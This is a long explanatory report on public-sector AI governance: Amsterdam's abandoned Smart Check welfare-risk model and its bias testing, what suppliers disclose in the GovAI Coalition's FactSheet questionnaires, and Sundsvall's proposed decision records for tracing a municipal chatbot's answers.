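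If groups differ in the share of members who need investigation, no model that wrongly flags people can equalise the share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate at once. But improving one fairness measure doesn't always make another worse, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it describes trade-offs between such measures as mathematically guaranteed.

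### The first tests and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Nationality and gender were not among the model's inputs, so other inputs must have acted as proxies for them.

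The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased the other way, wrongly flagging women and Dutch people more often.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. A case with a weight of 2 counts as if it appeared twice. The team gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the other two groups. This weakened the link between high scores and traits common among migrants. The team needed data on nationality to find and reduce the bias, so leaving nationality out of the city's records would have made both harder.

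On past applications, the correction made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown. Full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, did even worse after the correction, an effect the city hadn't checked for.

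Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, pointed out in a letter that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. If the city fixed that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. As more characteristics are combined, the number of groups grows quickly, and the groups soon become too small to test.

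### The pilot

The city began using Smart Check on real applications in spring or summer 2023 (the sources disagree about the month) and stopped by the end of August. City councillors had learned of the project only that March. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt the council was "being informed" instead of having a vote.

Smart Check flagged welfare applications for investigation, but employees decided who received welfare. According to its public entry in the Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation from Dutch), one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. Staff also received training and instructions to stop them from trusting the model too much.

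After nearly 1,600 applications, the model had increased the number of investigations, the opposite of what the city wanted. It was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The bias had also returned, but in the other direction:

| Who or what did the screening | By nationality, likelier to be wrongly flagged | By gender, likelier to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
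| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, past applications | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model now made the same kind of biased errors as the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on.

The extra investigations are easier to explain than the bias. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because the model had learned from data in which investigation-worthy cases were far more common than in real life. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has established why the bias changed direction, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows one way it could happen. Suppose a model flags everyone with more than three past addresses, and that there are 1,000 applications from each group in each period:

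| Applications | Group | Did not need investigation | Of those, wrongly flagged | False positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past investigations | Dutch | 500 | 140 | 14% |
| Past investigations | Non-Dutch | 400 | 140 | 14% |
| All new applications | Dutch | 900 | 270 | 27% |
| All new applications | Non-Dutch | 900 | 225 | 22.5% |

The model passes the test on past investigations. It applies the same rule to new applications but is now 20% more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people, because the new applicants differ from the people investigated before. Caseworkers had tended to investigate non-Dutch people who had moved often, so the old files made frequent moves look more common among blameless non-Dutch applicants (35%) than they were (25%). The test on past files could not detect this because it left out everyone the caseworkers had not investigated. False alarms also rose in both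 groups, because far more of the new applicants had nothing wrong with their applications.

Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of women and 9% of men, that would be 88 women and 72 men, a ratio of 1.22. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap of at least 16 people would arise by chance nearly one time in five. If the error rates were twice as high, a ratio this uneven would arise by chance only about one time in twenty.

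This may help explain why the city's account is much milder. Openresearch.amsterdam calls the bias analysis inconclusive because the city couldn't determine whether the model discriminated. It also reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Lighthouse Reports has published the figures behind its version, so outsiders can at least check them.

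### The decision to stop

De Koning and some of his colleagues wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to end the project, arguing that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. He afterwards told the city council that he would have found a biased pilot "very difficult to justify", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The council endorsed his decision in April 2024.

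His reason was that the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Only weeks before, the city's audit office had urged the executive to discuss with the council how certain the city should be. The executive agreed to do so in its formal reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and to take responsibility for approving high-risk algorithms itself. The letter doesn't mention Smart Check, but the pilot's result would have been easier to interpret if the city had agreed beforehand on how large a gap it would tolerate and how many applications it needed to measure one. No test can prove with certainty that a model or a caseworker never discriminates.

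The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

### What outsiders contributed

The city found the most serious faults itself, by testing the first model and then watching the pilot. Outsiders improved the model and supplied arguments against it. The Participation Council got the city to remove age from the model, and de Zwart had warned about the limits of the correction before the pilot began. Groot Wassink's remark about justified criticism suggests that public scrutiny also made it harder for the city to continue despite the problems.

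The journalists' analysis came too late to influence the decision, but it tested a new way of auditing a public model. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports recalls its surprise when the city immediately handed over everything it had requested, including the code and the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' results, so the reporters wrote tests for officials to run on the real data, and the officials returned only totals. The tests covered eight demographic groupings, three datasets, and the model before and after the correction. They confirmed the city's main findings and revealed the bias against parents.

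Other cities could copy this arrangement, but it depends on trust, because officials could have altered the totals and the reporters could not have checked them against the individual records. The reporters saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases. Some of its new figures also differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall conclusions stayed the same.

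The public register has been less useful. The entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists it as out of use. But the entry still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the old process and assesses applications better than staff do. It omits what happened in the pilot, so someone who read only the entry might not understand why the city gave up the model.

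### Whether such a model should exist

By the end, people on both sides knew a lot about how Smart Check worked but still disagreed about whether the city should have built it. De Zwart granted that the city had used every recommended tool, including a human rights assessment, but thought it had gone ahead with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, a government should not use data on past behaviour to judge what individual citizens will do. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied for it.

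Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, had distrusted the project from the start and was not surprised by its results. She agreed that the existing process was discriminatory too, and said the council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork and the suspicion that recipients face.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the decision because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Many of de Zwart's criticisms also apply to those caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" He noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city has postponed its promised report on that bias several times.

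Berkers and Chen are right that stopping the model did nothing for people whom caseworkers wrongly flag. But the pilot gave the city little reason to think Smart Check would have treated them better, and replacing one biased process with another would have cost money and used more personal data. The stronger lesson from their argument is that the city should act on what it learned about its caseworkers, which it could do without a model.

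Bodaar, who had helped lead the effort, told the reporters that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again: "Niente, zero, nada." Dutch organizations still disagree about whether governments should use risk profiling. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that reviews algorithms for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Amnesty International wants to ban risk-profiling algorithms throughout government, and in June 2026 it called on public bodies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Amsterdam's executive had rejected a general ban on algorithms in its 2023 letter as undesirable and unnecessary.

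Better safeguards may not win over the people most affected. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises research on benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions, using Smart Check as an example. Offering recipients a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in the design of such systems. Amsterdam did that, but it gave the Participation Council no power to stop the project, and in 2024 the city council repealed the ordinance that had established the body (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

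## What suppliers disclose to governments in standard questionnaires

Amsterdam could share Smart Check's code and run tests on it for reporters because the city had built the model itself. An agency that buys AI can't publish information its supplier never gave it. Most public-sector AI comes from private suppliers, according to Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) likewise describes American governments as often buying AI rather than developing it. The share from suppliers may be lower in US federal agencies. One survey found 157 uses of AI there, nearly half of them from suppliers or partnerships with suppliers, according to the Knight Institute essay *Transparency's AI Problem*.

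### Asking agencies for their records

In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Brauneis and Goodman tested how much outsiders could learn about six widely used prediction programs, in areas such as bail, child protection and policing. They filed 42 public-records requests in 23 states to find out what policy judgements the programs contained and whether the programs were useful and fair.

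Of the agencies that answered, only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania provided both the formula for its child-protection tool and substantial detail about how the tool was developed. The county had commissioned it from academic researchers. Other agencies often didn't know what data the developers had used for training, or even which facts about a person went into a prediction.

Brauneis and Goodman concluded that agencies' lack of useful records to release was a bigger obstacle than trade secrecy, although some suppliers made exaggerated secrecy claims. Either nobody had written the records, or the supplier had written them and kept them.

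They also concluded that agencies could become much more transparent without releasing code in most cases, by recording the choices that people made before and after writing it. Brauneis and Goodman listed eight kinds of information that an agency's records should ideally contain. The examples below are invented, for a tool that scores calls to a child-protection hotline:

| Information | What the record might state |
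|---|---|
| Goal of the prediction and how staff use it | Scores help staff decide which calls to investigate |
| Data that were relevant and available | Welfare and court records, but no private medical records |
| Data considered and left out | Race, with the reasons for excluding it |
| Exactly what the tool predicts | Whether a court will remove the child from home within two years |
| Analytical technique | Logistic regression |
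| Main policy choices | How many needless investigations are acceptable for each dangerous case found |
| Validation studies, audits and logs | How often high scores proved right, by year and by group |
| Explanation of the tool and its results | Which facts raised the score for a given call |

A supplier could provide its part of this disclosure in a few pages without revealing enough for a competitor to copy the product. Officials would have to write the rest, because a company should not decide how many families a county may needlessly investigate. If officials have never discussed that question, anyone who files a records request will at least learn that.

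### Trade secrecy in public purchasing

Secrecy becomes a larger problem once good records exist. In the United States, anyone can request government records under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) or a similar state law, but these laws don't directly cover private companies. NASA received dozens of FOIA requests after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. The Knight Institute essay notes that none of them could obtain the records of United Space Alliance, the contractor with major responsibility for the shuttle.

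FOIA applies only to records that an agency controls. Courts and agencies have often taken this to exclude the code of software that the agency merely licenses. Some agencies have also promised suppliers not to treat their tools as ordinary public records.

Even when an agency controls a record, it can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this easier in 2019, in a case about a newspaper's request for data on shops' food stamp revenue. Companies had generally needed to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. The court dropped that test, at least for information that a business keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A 2016 amendment makes withholding harder, since it allows agencies to withhold records only if they reasonably foresee harm from releasing them. The essay calls the resulting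 breadth of protection uncertain.

Suppliers have some reason to worry that disclosure could help their competitors. Businesses make the vast majority of FOIA requests, and some use them to gather intelligence on rivals. That is a reason to protect a company's methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold the error rate of a product the public is paying for.

An agency's power to insist on disclosure is greatest before it signs a contract. The Knight Institute essay therefore proposes that governments consider a bidder's openness alongside its price and make contracts conditional on sharing data. A small town that tried this alone might lose the bidder, so it makes sense for governments to ask together.

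### The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet

When San José, California, asked companies about privacy and their use of data, the companies were hesitant to answer. Staff in other governments told the city they had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form what became the GovAI Coalition, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. By August 2025, the coalition counted more than 850 member agencies (GovAI Coalition, 2025).

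In March 2024 it published a questionnaire for suppliers, the AI FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues count 23 open-ended questions. One version, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, has 24 boxes, two of which are just for the names of the supplier and the system. The rest cover these subjects:

| Subject | What the supplier has to describe |
|---|---|
| Use | The system's purpose, intended field and default settings |
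| Data | How the supplier trained the system, on what data and with what legal rights; what data it used for testing |
| Model | The kind of model, its inputs and outputs, how often it changes, and whether a buyer can stay on the current version |
| Performance | The measures, the current results, and how a buyer can monitor them |
| Limits | Conditions in which the system works well or badly, how it handles unusual cases, and what errors it can make |
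| Bias | Known biases, how the supplier manages them, and whether the agency can read any study of them |
| People | How the system explains its results, whether staff can override it, how to report problems, and whether people with disabilities can use it |
| Rules | Relevant regulations, data protection standards, and the supplier's policy on responsible AI |

These are mostly good questions, and they cover much of what Brauneis and Goodman wanted from developers. They don't cover data the supplier considered and left out, or the reasons for preferring one kind of error to another. Only the supplier fills in the form, so it can't replace the agency's own record of why the agency wanted the system.

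Under the GovAI Coalition's guide for agencies, the supplier completes the FactSheet during the purchase, purchasing officers make sure that it does, and the agency's chief AI officer or equivalent reviews the answers. In practice, some agencies formally require the form, while others ask for it in early conversations. The coalition also keeps completed forms in a searchable registry. According to the coalition's registration form, suppliers that join the registry pledge to complete a FactSheet for every AI system they intend to sell to governments and to keep it up to date. The coalition mainly checks whether the answers are complete, leaving each agency to judge whether they are accurate.

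A supplier's answer on a form is only a claim, so the GovAI Coalition also wrote standard contract clauses. In an early presentation, the coalition said these would "give agencies more teeth on AI-specific issues". A Carnegie Endowment article (2024), co-written by a San José employee, called the FactSheet and these clauses the two documents most critical to reforming how governments buy AI.

### What suppliers wrote

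Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025, some public and some restricted. They scored the answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit. A score of 1 means the supplier gave little or no relevant information, 2 means some general information, and 3 means specific information. Two researchers scored each answer separately and then settled their disagreements.

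Suppliers did best at explaining what their systems were for and where they shouldn't be used. On this subject 16 of the 39 got the top score, often for plain descriptions of a task such as helping staff process building permits. They did much worse on training data:

| Score | FactSheets | Example of an answer about training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | A system that recognises objects in city streets: the company used in-house and commercial datasets "collected with proprietary methods" |
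| 2 | 10 | A chatbot for residents: it learned from web pages that the supplier's government customers had already published |
| 3 | 7 | A writing assistant: it learned from a random sample of text by people with free personal accounts, after the supplier removed identifying details |

Even most of the middle group left out things a buyer would want to know. One supplier had trained a permit-review tool on past project files from cities' permitting departments, but didn't name the cities. A town with old wooden houses wouldn't be able to tell whether the tool was trained mainly on files from places full of new apartment blocks.

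More than half of the FactSheets contained no performance results. The paper first gives 22 as the number with the lowest score for evaluation, the same as for training data, but its detailed account puts the number without results at 21. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no figures. No supplier got the top score for performance, which required both results and an explanation of how the supplier had obtained them. No supplier reported results on a publicly available dataset, which would have let buyers compare products.

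The form's design probably made evasion easier. The box on training data contains four questions, and the last is whether the supplier obtained all the data legally. The street-imaging company said it had, but wrote almost nothing in reply to the other three. The first question in the performance box is what the measures are, so a supplier can write "accuracy" and appear to have answered the whole box. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* separates its questions more, with individual lines for items such as the cutoff date of the training data and boxes to mark whether the supplier provided each one. Gaps are much easier to see on a list like that, although a tick doesn't prove that the answer is any good.

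### What "90% response accuracy" leaves out

One supplier that did give a figure reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose that the product is a chatbot that answers residents' questions, and that a city is thinking of buying it. The city would still need to know:

- What counted as accurate. An answer might be true but leave out the deadline that the resident needed, and the supplier might have excluded questions that the chatbot declined to answer.
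- Where the test questions came from. Real questions from residents are usually messier than ones that the supplier's staff make up, and some of the questions may have been in the training data.
- How many questions there were. If the chatbot got 45 out of 50 right, its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. With 4,500 out of 5,000, the range would be about 89% to 91%.
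- What went wrong in the other 10%. Giving the wrong opening hours for a library is a nuisance, but wrongly telling people that they don't qualify for housing aid could cost them their homes.
- Whether some residents got worse answers. If 900 of 1,000 questions were in English and the chatbot got 93% of them right, it could get only 63% of the 100 Spanish ones right and still score 90% overall.
- Which version the supplier tested, and whether it or the company behind the underlying model has changed anything since.
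- How well the city's current website or telephone staff do on the same questions.

For other kinds of systems, "accuracy" can mislead even more. If one street photograph in ten shows a derelict building, a program that always answers "not derelict" is 90% accurate but never finds one. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore treat an evaluation as a measure and a dataset, and a buyer needs to know about both.

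Another supplier reported that its office chatbot had reached 79.5% on its measure of precision, against a target of 90%. It explained that an answer had to be correct and address the specific question. This is more informative than the other supplier's unexplained 90%, but a hurried official comparing the two forms might choose the other product. A candid supplier can therefore lose a sale, at least when its competitors are vague.

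### Three purposes for one form

Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked for suppliers and ten who worked for public agencies to find out why the answers were so thin. They found that people wanted the FactSheet to serve three purposes that often conflicted.

Many suppliers saw the FactSheet as promotion. The registry works like a marketplace, and the FactSheet may be the first thing a customer reads about a product. One supplier hoped to "maximize the eyeballs", and the forms contain phrases such as "always-available, tireless, and patient support". Suppliers also answered the question about performance with commercial benefits, including a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Saving that time could be useful to a police department, but the figure doesn't show whether the faster reports are correct. Some officials were happy with this approach. One didn't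 care how a product worked and only wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?"

Other officials hoped to use the answers to decide whether a system met their legal and technical requirements and whether its risks were acceptable. One was always thinking about training data because of the risks to women and people of color. Most suppliers also favoured more rigorous evaluation, often because they thought it would set their products apart. But both sides recognised that many agencies lack the expertise to interpret technical answers. Agencies often rely instead on general certifications, such as SOC 2 for information security, which don't show whether a model is accurate or biased.

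Suppliers and officials also used the form to start a relationship. An official described a supplier that gave an imperfect answer because it "felt safe" and knew that the agency wasn't trying to catch it out. The two then worked together to improve the system.

The first two purposes conflict most directly. An assessor most wants to read about a product's failures, which a company is very unlikely to put in an advertisement. The conflict is worse because the same public document has to serve both purposes.

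### Why suppliers say so little

Suppliers were cautious because they worried that rivals could use details of their prompts or fine-tuning to copy a product. One warned that "everything's FOIAed", so an answer could end up with a competitor. Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge".

Suppliers' fear of disclosure under FOIA seems somewhat exaggerated, given how much commercial information agencies can lawfully withhold, though state laws vary. Answers on the FactSheet may become public without a records request. An earlier version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, carried a warning at the top of the page that the coalition might publish suppliers' answers. The coalition could reduce the risk to suppliers by splitting the form into a public part and a confidential annex for buyers. Prompts could go in the annex, but test results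 and known limitations should stay in the public part because they reveal little about how to copy a product.

Other suppliers couldn't answer because they didn't know. Many build their products on a large company's model, such as GPT-4, and have no access to its training data. The large developers disclose so little about this data that their customers can't provide the missing information in a questionnaire. Some suppliers suggested adding standard options for the most common models, because "everyone is using GPT". This would save time and show which questions only the original developer could answer.

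A supplier that builds on GPT-4 can test its own product without access to the model's internals. A company that sells a permit assistant, for example, can run it on 500 old applications and count the mistakes, whatever model it uses. A supplier that doesn't know what data the model was trained on can reasonably leave that part of a questionnaire blank, but it should still be able to answer questions about performance.

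These explanations come from a fairly narrow group. None of the suppliers interviewed had more than 200 employees, and small firms may fear competitors more than a company like Microsoft does. All participants came from organisations involved with the coalition or evaluating or using AI. Companies that avoid voluntary disclosure altogether may well reveal less. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which helped them gain trust but might have made them more sympathetic to the project.

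### From answers to tests

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that agencies should stop treating a completed FactSheet as an evaluation and use it to begin an inquiry. They do not conclude that FactSheets have failed. *New research*, a summary from co-author Ravit Dotan's company, TechBetter, states more bluntly that suppliers "are not providing useful information for decision making". It calls relationship building the most viable of the three purposes.

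Officials can still use a vague answer to decide what to ask next. One supplier wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could ask who the reviewers are, how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the system. If they have overruled it only twice in 10,000 cases, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving its outputs with little scrutiny. Another supplier wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". An official could describe the agency's intended use and ask for results from a similar customer.

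The researchers recommend combining the form with independent audits, trial projects or direct tests of the system. They also advise the GovAI Coalition not to base any certificate of quality on FactSheets alone, and suggest that governments tell one another about their experiences with suppliers. The coalition's original plan for the registry included a similar idea, in which agencies would report which products they had used and could review their experience.

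Their advice is sensible, but the study can't show how well it works. A few people described relationships that had led to better disclosure, but nobody compared agencies that asked follow-up questions with agencies that didn't. The researchers present the combination of documents and tests as a hypothesis. A friendly relationship could also make officials reluctant to press a supplier, especially once the contract is signed and switching would be expensive. Virginia's form has a safeguard against this. If a reviewer marks the documentation as insufficient, the agency must request more before it goes ahead.

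Direct tests also avoid most of the suppliers' objections. A city that wants a chatbot could take 300 real questions from its telephone line, remove personal details, and have experienced staff write down what a correct answer must include. It could then put the same questions to every product on its shortlist. For a chatbot that is right about 90% of the time, 300 questions would measure its accuracy to within three or four percentage points, and the city could include enough Spanish questions to reveal a large gap in accuracy between languages. No supplier would have to reveal its prompts or code. The city could repeat the test whenever a supplier updated its product.

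Many small towns couldn't do this alone, but the coalition could maintain shared sets of questions for common uses and keep some of them private.

Tests would also help the public. What a supplier tells an official in a follow-up meeting may never reach the registry, so the city's relationship with the supplier can improve while the public FactSheet stays vague. Test results that the city produces are its own records, which it can publish unless it has signed a contract that forbids it. A resident who requests them is also much less likely to be told that they belong to the supplier.

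## Recording how each answer or decision was produced

A **decision record** is a log of the inputs, settings, sources and model version behind a single answer or decision. Testing a city's chatbot on 300 questions shows roughly how often it goes wrong, but finding out what happened when it gave a particular resident a wrong answer requires a decision record. Sundsvall, a Swedish municipality of about 100,000 people, worked out what such a record could contain while developing a platform for AI assistants. *Openness And Transparency by Design* (Persson and Zhang, 2025) is a study of the project.

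### Sundsvall's open platform

In May 2023 the municipality of Sundsvall ruled out ChatGPT for wide use in public services because nobody outside OpenAI could see how it worked and because it ran on American-owned cloud services. *Arbetet genomfört, nu skalar vi upp lösningen* (Sundsvalls kommun, 2023) describes the alternative the municipality wanted, a platform on which it could create many assistants, choose a language model for each, and process sensitive data in its own data centre if necessary. The start-up Inoo Labs and a partner company won the contract.

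The team began with two trial assistants. One answered questions from the municipality's website, such as how to apply for a building permit, and the other handled technical questions for a municipally owned internet provider. The first assistant for the public, on adult education, opened in May 2024. By then, according to the project owner, creating a new assistant took hours instead of weeks or months. People from a department would bring their documents and try out different models with the IT team.

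Persson and Zhang derive five design principles from the project:

- **Transparency.** The platform supports open models and provides information about how it processes data and produces answers.
- **Model independence.** Staff can replace a language model without rebuilding the platform.
- **Open source.** Anyone can use and change the platform's code, which should make the municipality less dependent on one supplier.
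- **Data ownership.** The municipality owns its data and the knowledge it builds up on the platform.
- **Interoperability.** Other software can use every function through a documented interface.

Only the transparency principle directly covers explaining an answer, but the other principles help make an explanation possible. A municipality that rents an AI service it can't inspect may never see the full prompt, and so can't record it.

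The study is better evidence of what the builders wanted than of how well the platform worked. Persson was the municipality's chief IT architect, helped design the platform and contributed to several of the documents the study uses, so the researchers had a close view of the project but not an independent one. They held six interviews with five people, three from the municipality or one of its companies and two from the supplier. None took part as residents who use the assistants. The paper mentions trying the website assistant on a wide range of questions but doesn't report how many it got right.

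Four of the principles appear in the May 2023 plan, and the municipality had required open source in its call for bids, so the principles also weren't really findings.

### The eight fields

The fields of the record follow the steps by which an assistant answers a question. Before anyone asks anything, a program divides the municipality's web pages and documents into passages. An **embedding model** turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same to each incoming question, and the program looks for the passage with the closest vector. A common measure of closeness is

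similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. With vectors of only two numbers, a question about preschool hours might be (0.8, 0.6), a passage about a preschool (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about a swimming pool (1, 0). The preschool passage scores 0.96 and the swimming pool 0.8, so the program picks the preschool. It then sends the question, the passage and a prompt to the language model, which writes the answer.

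Persson and Zhang illustrate the record with a question about a preschool called Solskenet:

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Question | What are the preschool's opening hours? |
| Prompt | An instruction to act as an assistant and guide to Sundsvall's residents and visitors |
| Settings | Temperature 0.4 |
| Embedding model | multilingual-e5-large |
| Source | The preschool's page on the municipality's website |
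| Retrieved data | The preschool's address; opens 06.00, closes 18.00 |
| Language model | SOLAR-0-70b, an open-weight model |
| Answer | The opening hours are 06.00–18.00 |

The temperature controls how much chance affects the answer. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time and gives each possible next piece a score, z. The probability of choosing piece i at temperature T is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

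Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model would write "06.00" 80% of the time and "06.30" 20% of the time. "06.30" would appear only 3% of the time at a temperature of 0.4 and 28% of the time at 1.5. Two residents can therefore ask the same question on the same day and get different answers.

The example is a design rather than a log of a real conversation. Sundsvalls kommun's *Transparens i beslut som fattas av en AI-tjänst* (2023) presented it as an idea of how a record could look, about seven months before the municipality opened its first public assistant. The document also proposed that residents should be able to download the record of any answer in an open format, and that public bodies should agree on a common standard. Persson and Zhang report that the platform could support transparency "to a certain extent", but they do not say which of the eight fields it logged.

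The 2023 prompt includes an instruction always to use the material provided and never to depart from it, which the later paper leaves out. If an assistant invented an answer, an investigator would want to know whether anyone had told it not to, so a record needs to include the prompt word for word.

### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose a parent asks the assistant when Solskenet opens, arrives at 06.00 as advised, and finds the door locked until 06.30. Each field could point to a different fault:

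| Field | What an investigator might find | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "When does the preschool open?", without a name | The assistant guessed which preschool the parent meant |
| Prompt | No instruction to keep to the supplied text | The model filled a gap with a guess |
| Settings | A temperature of 1.5 | Chance had too much influence |
| Embedding model | A model that handles Swedish badly | The search matched the question to the wrong passage |
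| Source | Last summer's timetable | Staff had left an old page in the collection |
| Retrieved data | The right page, but only the half without the hours | The program divided the page badly |
| Language model | A replacement that staff installed the day before | The new model makes mistakes that the old one didn't |
| Answer | "06.00", although the retrieved data have "06.30" | The model got the time wrong |

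When an answer gives the wrong time, the most useful check is to compare it with the retrieved data. If the data have the correct time, the language model introduced the error. If the data have the same wrong time, somebody needs to correct the web page, and changing the model won't help.

The investigator can also run the question 100 more times with the same passage, prompt, settings and model. If the wrong time appears in about 3 of the answers, lowering the temperature may be enough. If it appears in all 100, the investigator can change the prompt or try another model.

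The record has to include the text that the assistant retrieved, not just a link to the source, because the page may change. Sundsvalls kommun (2025) explains that the platform behind its contact centre's assistant continuously reads in current information. If someone corrects Solskenet's hours on Tuesday, the link in Monday's record will lead to the corrected page, and the investigator will wrongly blame the language model for Monday's wrong answer.

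For the same reason, the record needs a date and time, which are missing from both the list of fields and the example. It would also help to include the passages that the search ranked just below the top one, since the right passage may be among them. Including the earlier part of the conversation would help too, because a question such as "And on Fridays?" makes no sense alone.

### What even a complete record can't explain

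Persson and Zhang adopt a demanding definition of transparency, a "human-level understanding of the inner workings of the model". Their record doesn't provide that, because an investigator can see the language model's input and output but not why the model produced those words. Knowing that the model is SOLAR isn't enough to establish what it learned from, and Persson and Zhang acknowledge that developers disclose little about their training data. They conclude that assistants must show people the sources of their answers so that people can check them.

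Even a correct answer with a matching source may not have come from that source. The model could have learned Solskenet's opening hours during training. The record alone would not reveal this, but the investigator could use it to repeat the question with the time in the retrieved passage changed to 07.00. If the model still answers 06.00, it is not using the passage, and its answers may become wrong when the hours change.

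Checking the source doesn't help if the source is wrong. A parent who follows the link to an outdated page will find the same wrong time and trust it more, so someone at the preschool has to keep the page up to date.

The eight fields also leave out what people do with an answer. This hardly matters for questions about opening hours, but Persson and Zhang mention plans for an assistant that would help officials write formal letters. If such a letter wrongly refused someone a service, an investigator would need to know whether the official had read the draft, changed it or overruled it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures arise from unclear roles or poor oversight, and that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss them. Recording the official's name, changes and reasons would fill part of the gap, but would also create a detailed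 log of each employee's work.

The municipality could alter its own log undetected unless it published a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, similar to the commitments that Kroll and colleagues propose.

### Privacy and storage

People tell chatbots more than they need to. A parent might ask whether the staff at Solskenet can give a child with epilepsy his medicine, and the record would then contain the child's health information. Records become more sensitive when assistants use personal files. Sundsvalls kommun lists a 2025 project on using AI with personal data in residents' online accounts, where the retrieved passage could be part of someone's case file. The project owner in Persson and Zhang's study imagined also analysing a person's behaviour for signs that they needed more help. He said transparency would matter much more in that case. The records would also be much more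 intrusive.

Removing personal details from a record can make it useless. UiPath, which sells automation software, lets customers keep prompts and outputs out of its audit logs, but customers who do this can't recover the prompts afterwards. An investigator could then see that a conversation took place, but not whether the answer was wrong. Masking only names and identity numbers is a reasonable compromise, though a rare illness may still identify a child in a small town.

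Deleting records early protects privacy too, and software makers differ on how early. Umbraco, which makes software for managing websites, deletes its AI logs after 14 days by default, so the logs would be gone if a parent complained after three weeks. Customers can change this setting. Workato, which makes automation software, keeps conversations for 90 days and can't delete one user's conversations sooner on request, according to its documentation page *Conversations*. This gives investigators more time but makes it harder for people to have their data erased.

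The records take up little space. At 10 kilobytes each, a million would need 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Repeating an old answer takes more storage because it requires the old model. SOLAR has about 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, as much as 14 million records. A municipality that often changes models, as the principle of model independence encourages, would have to store several of them. If it uses a closed model through a company's service, it can't store the model and may be unable to repeat an answer once the company retires that version.

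### From Intric to Eneo

The platform was originally called Intric. Sundsvall had earlier worked with four other municipalities to develop Open ePlatform, a system for online public services. More than 200 municipalities and other public organisations use that system, but it had become too dependent on individual companies. Sundsvall published Intric's code in November 2024 and said in *AI-plattformen Intric släppt som öppen källkod* (Sundsvalls kommun, 2024) that it was putting extra effort into documentation and openness to avoid the same problem.

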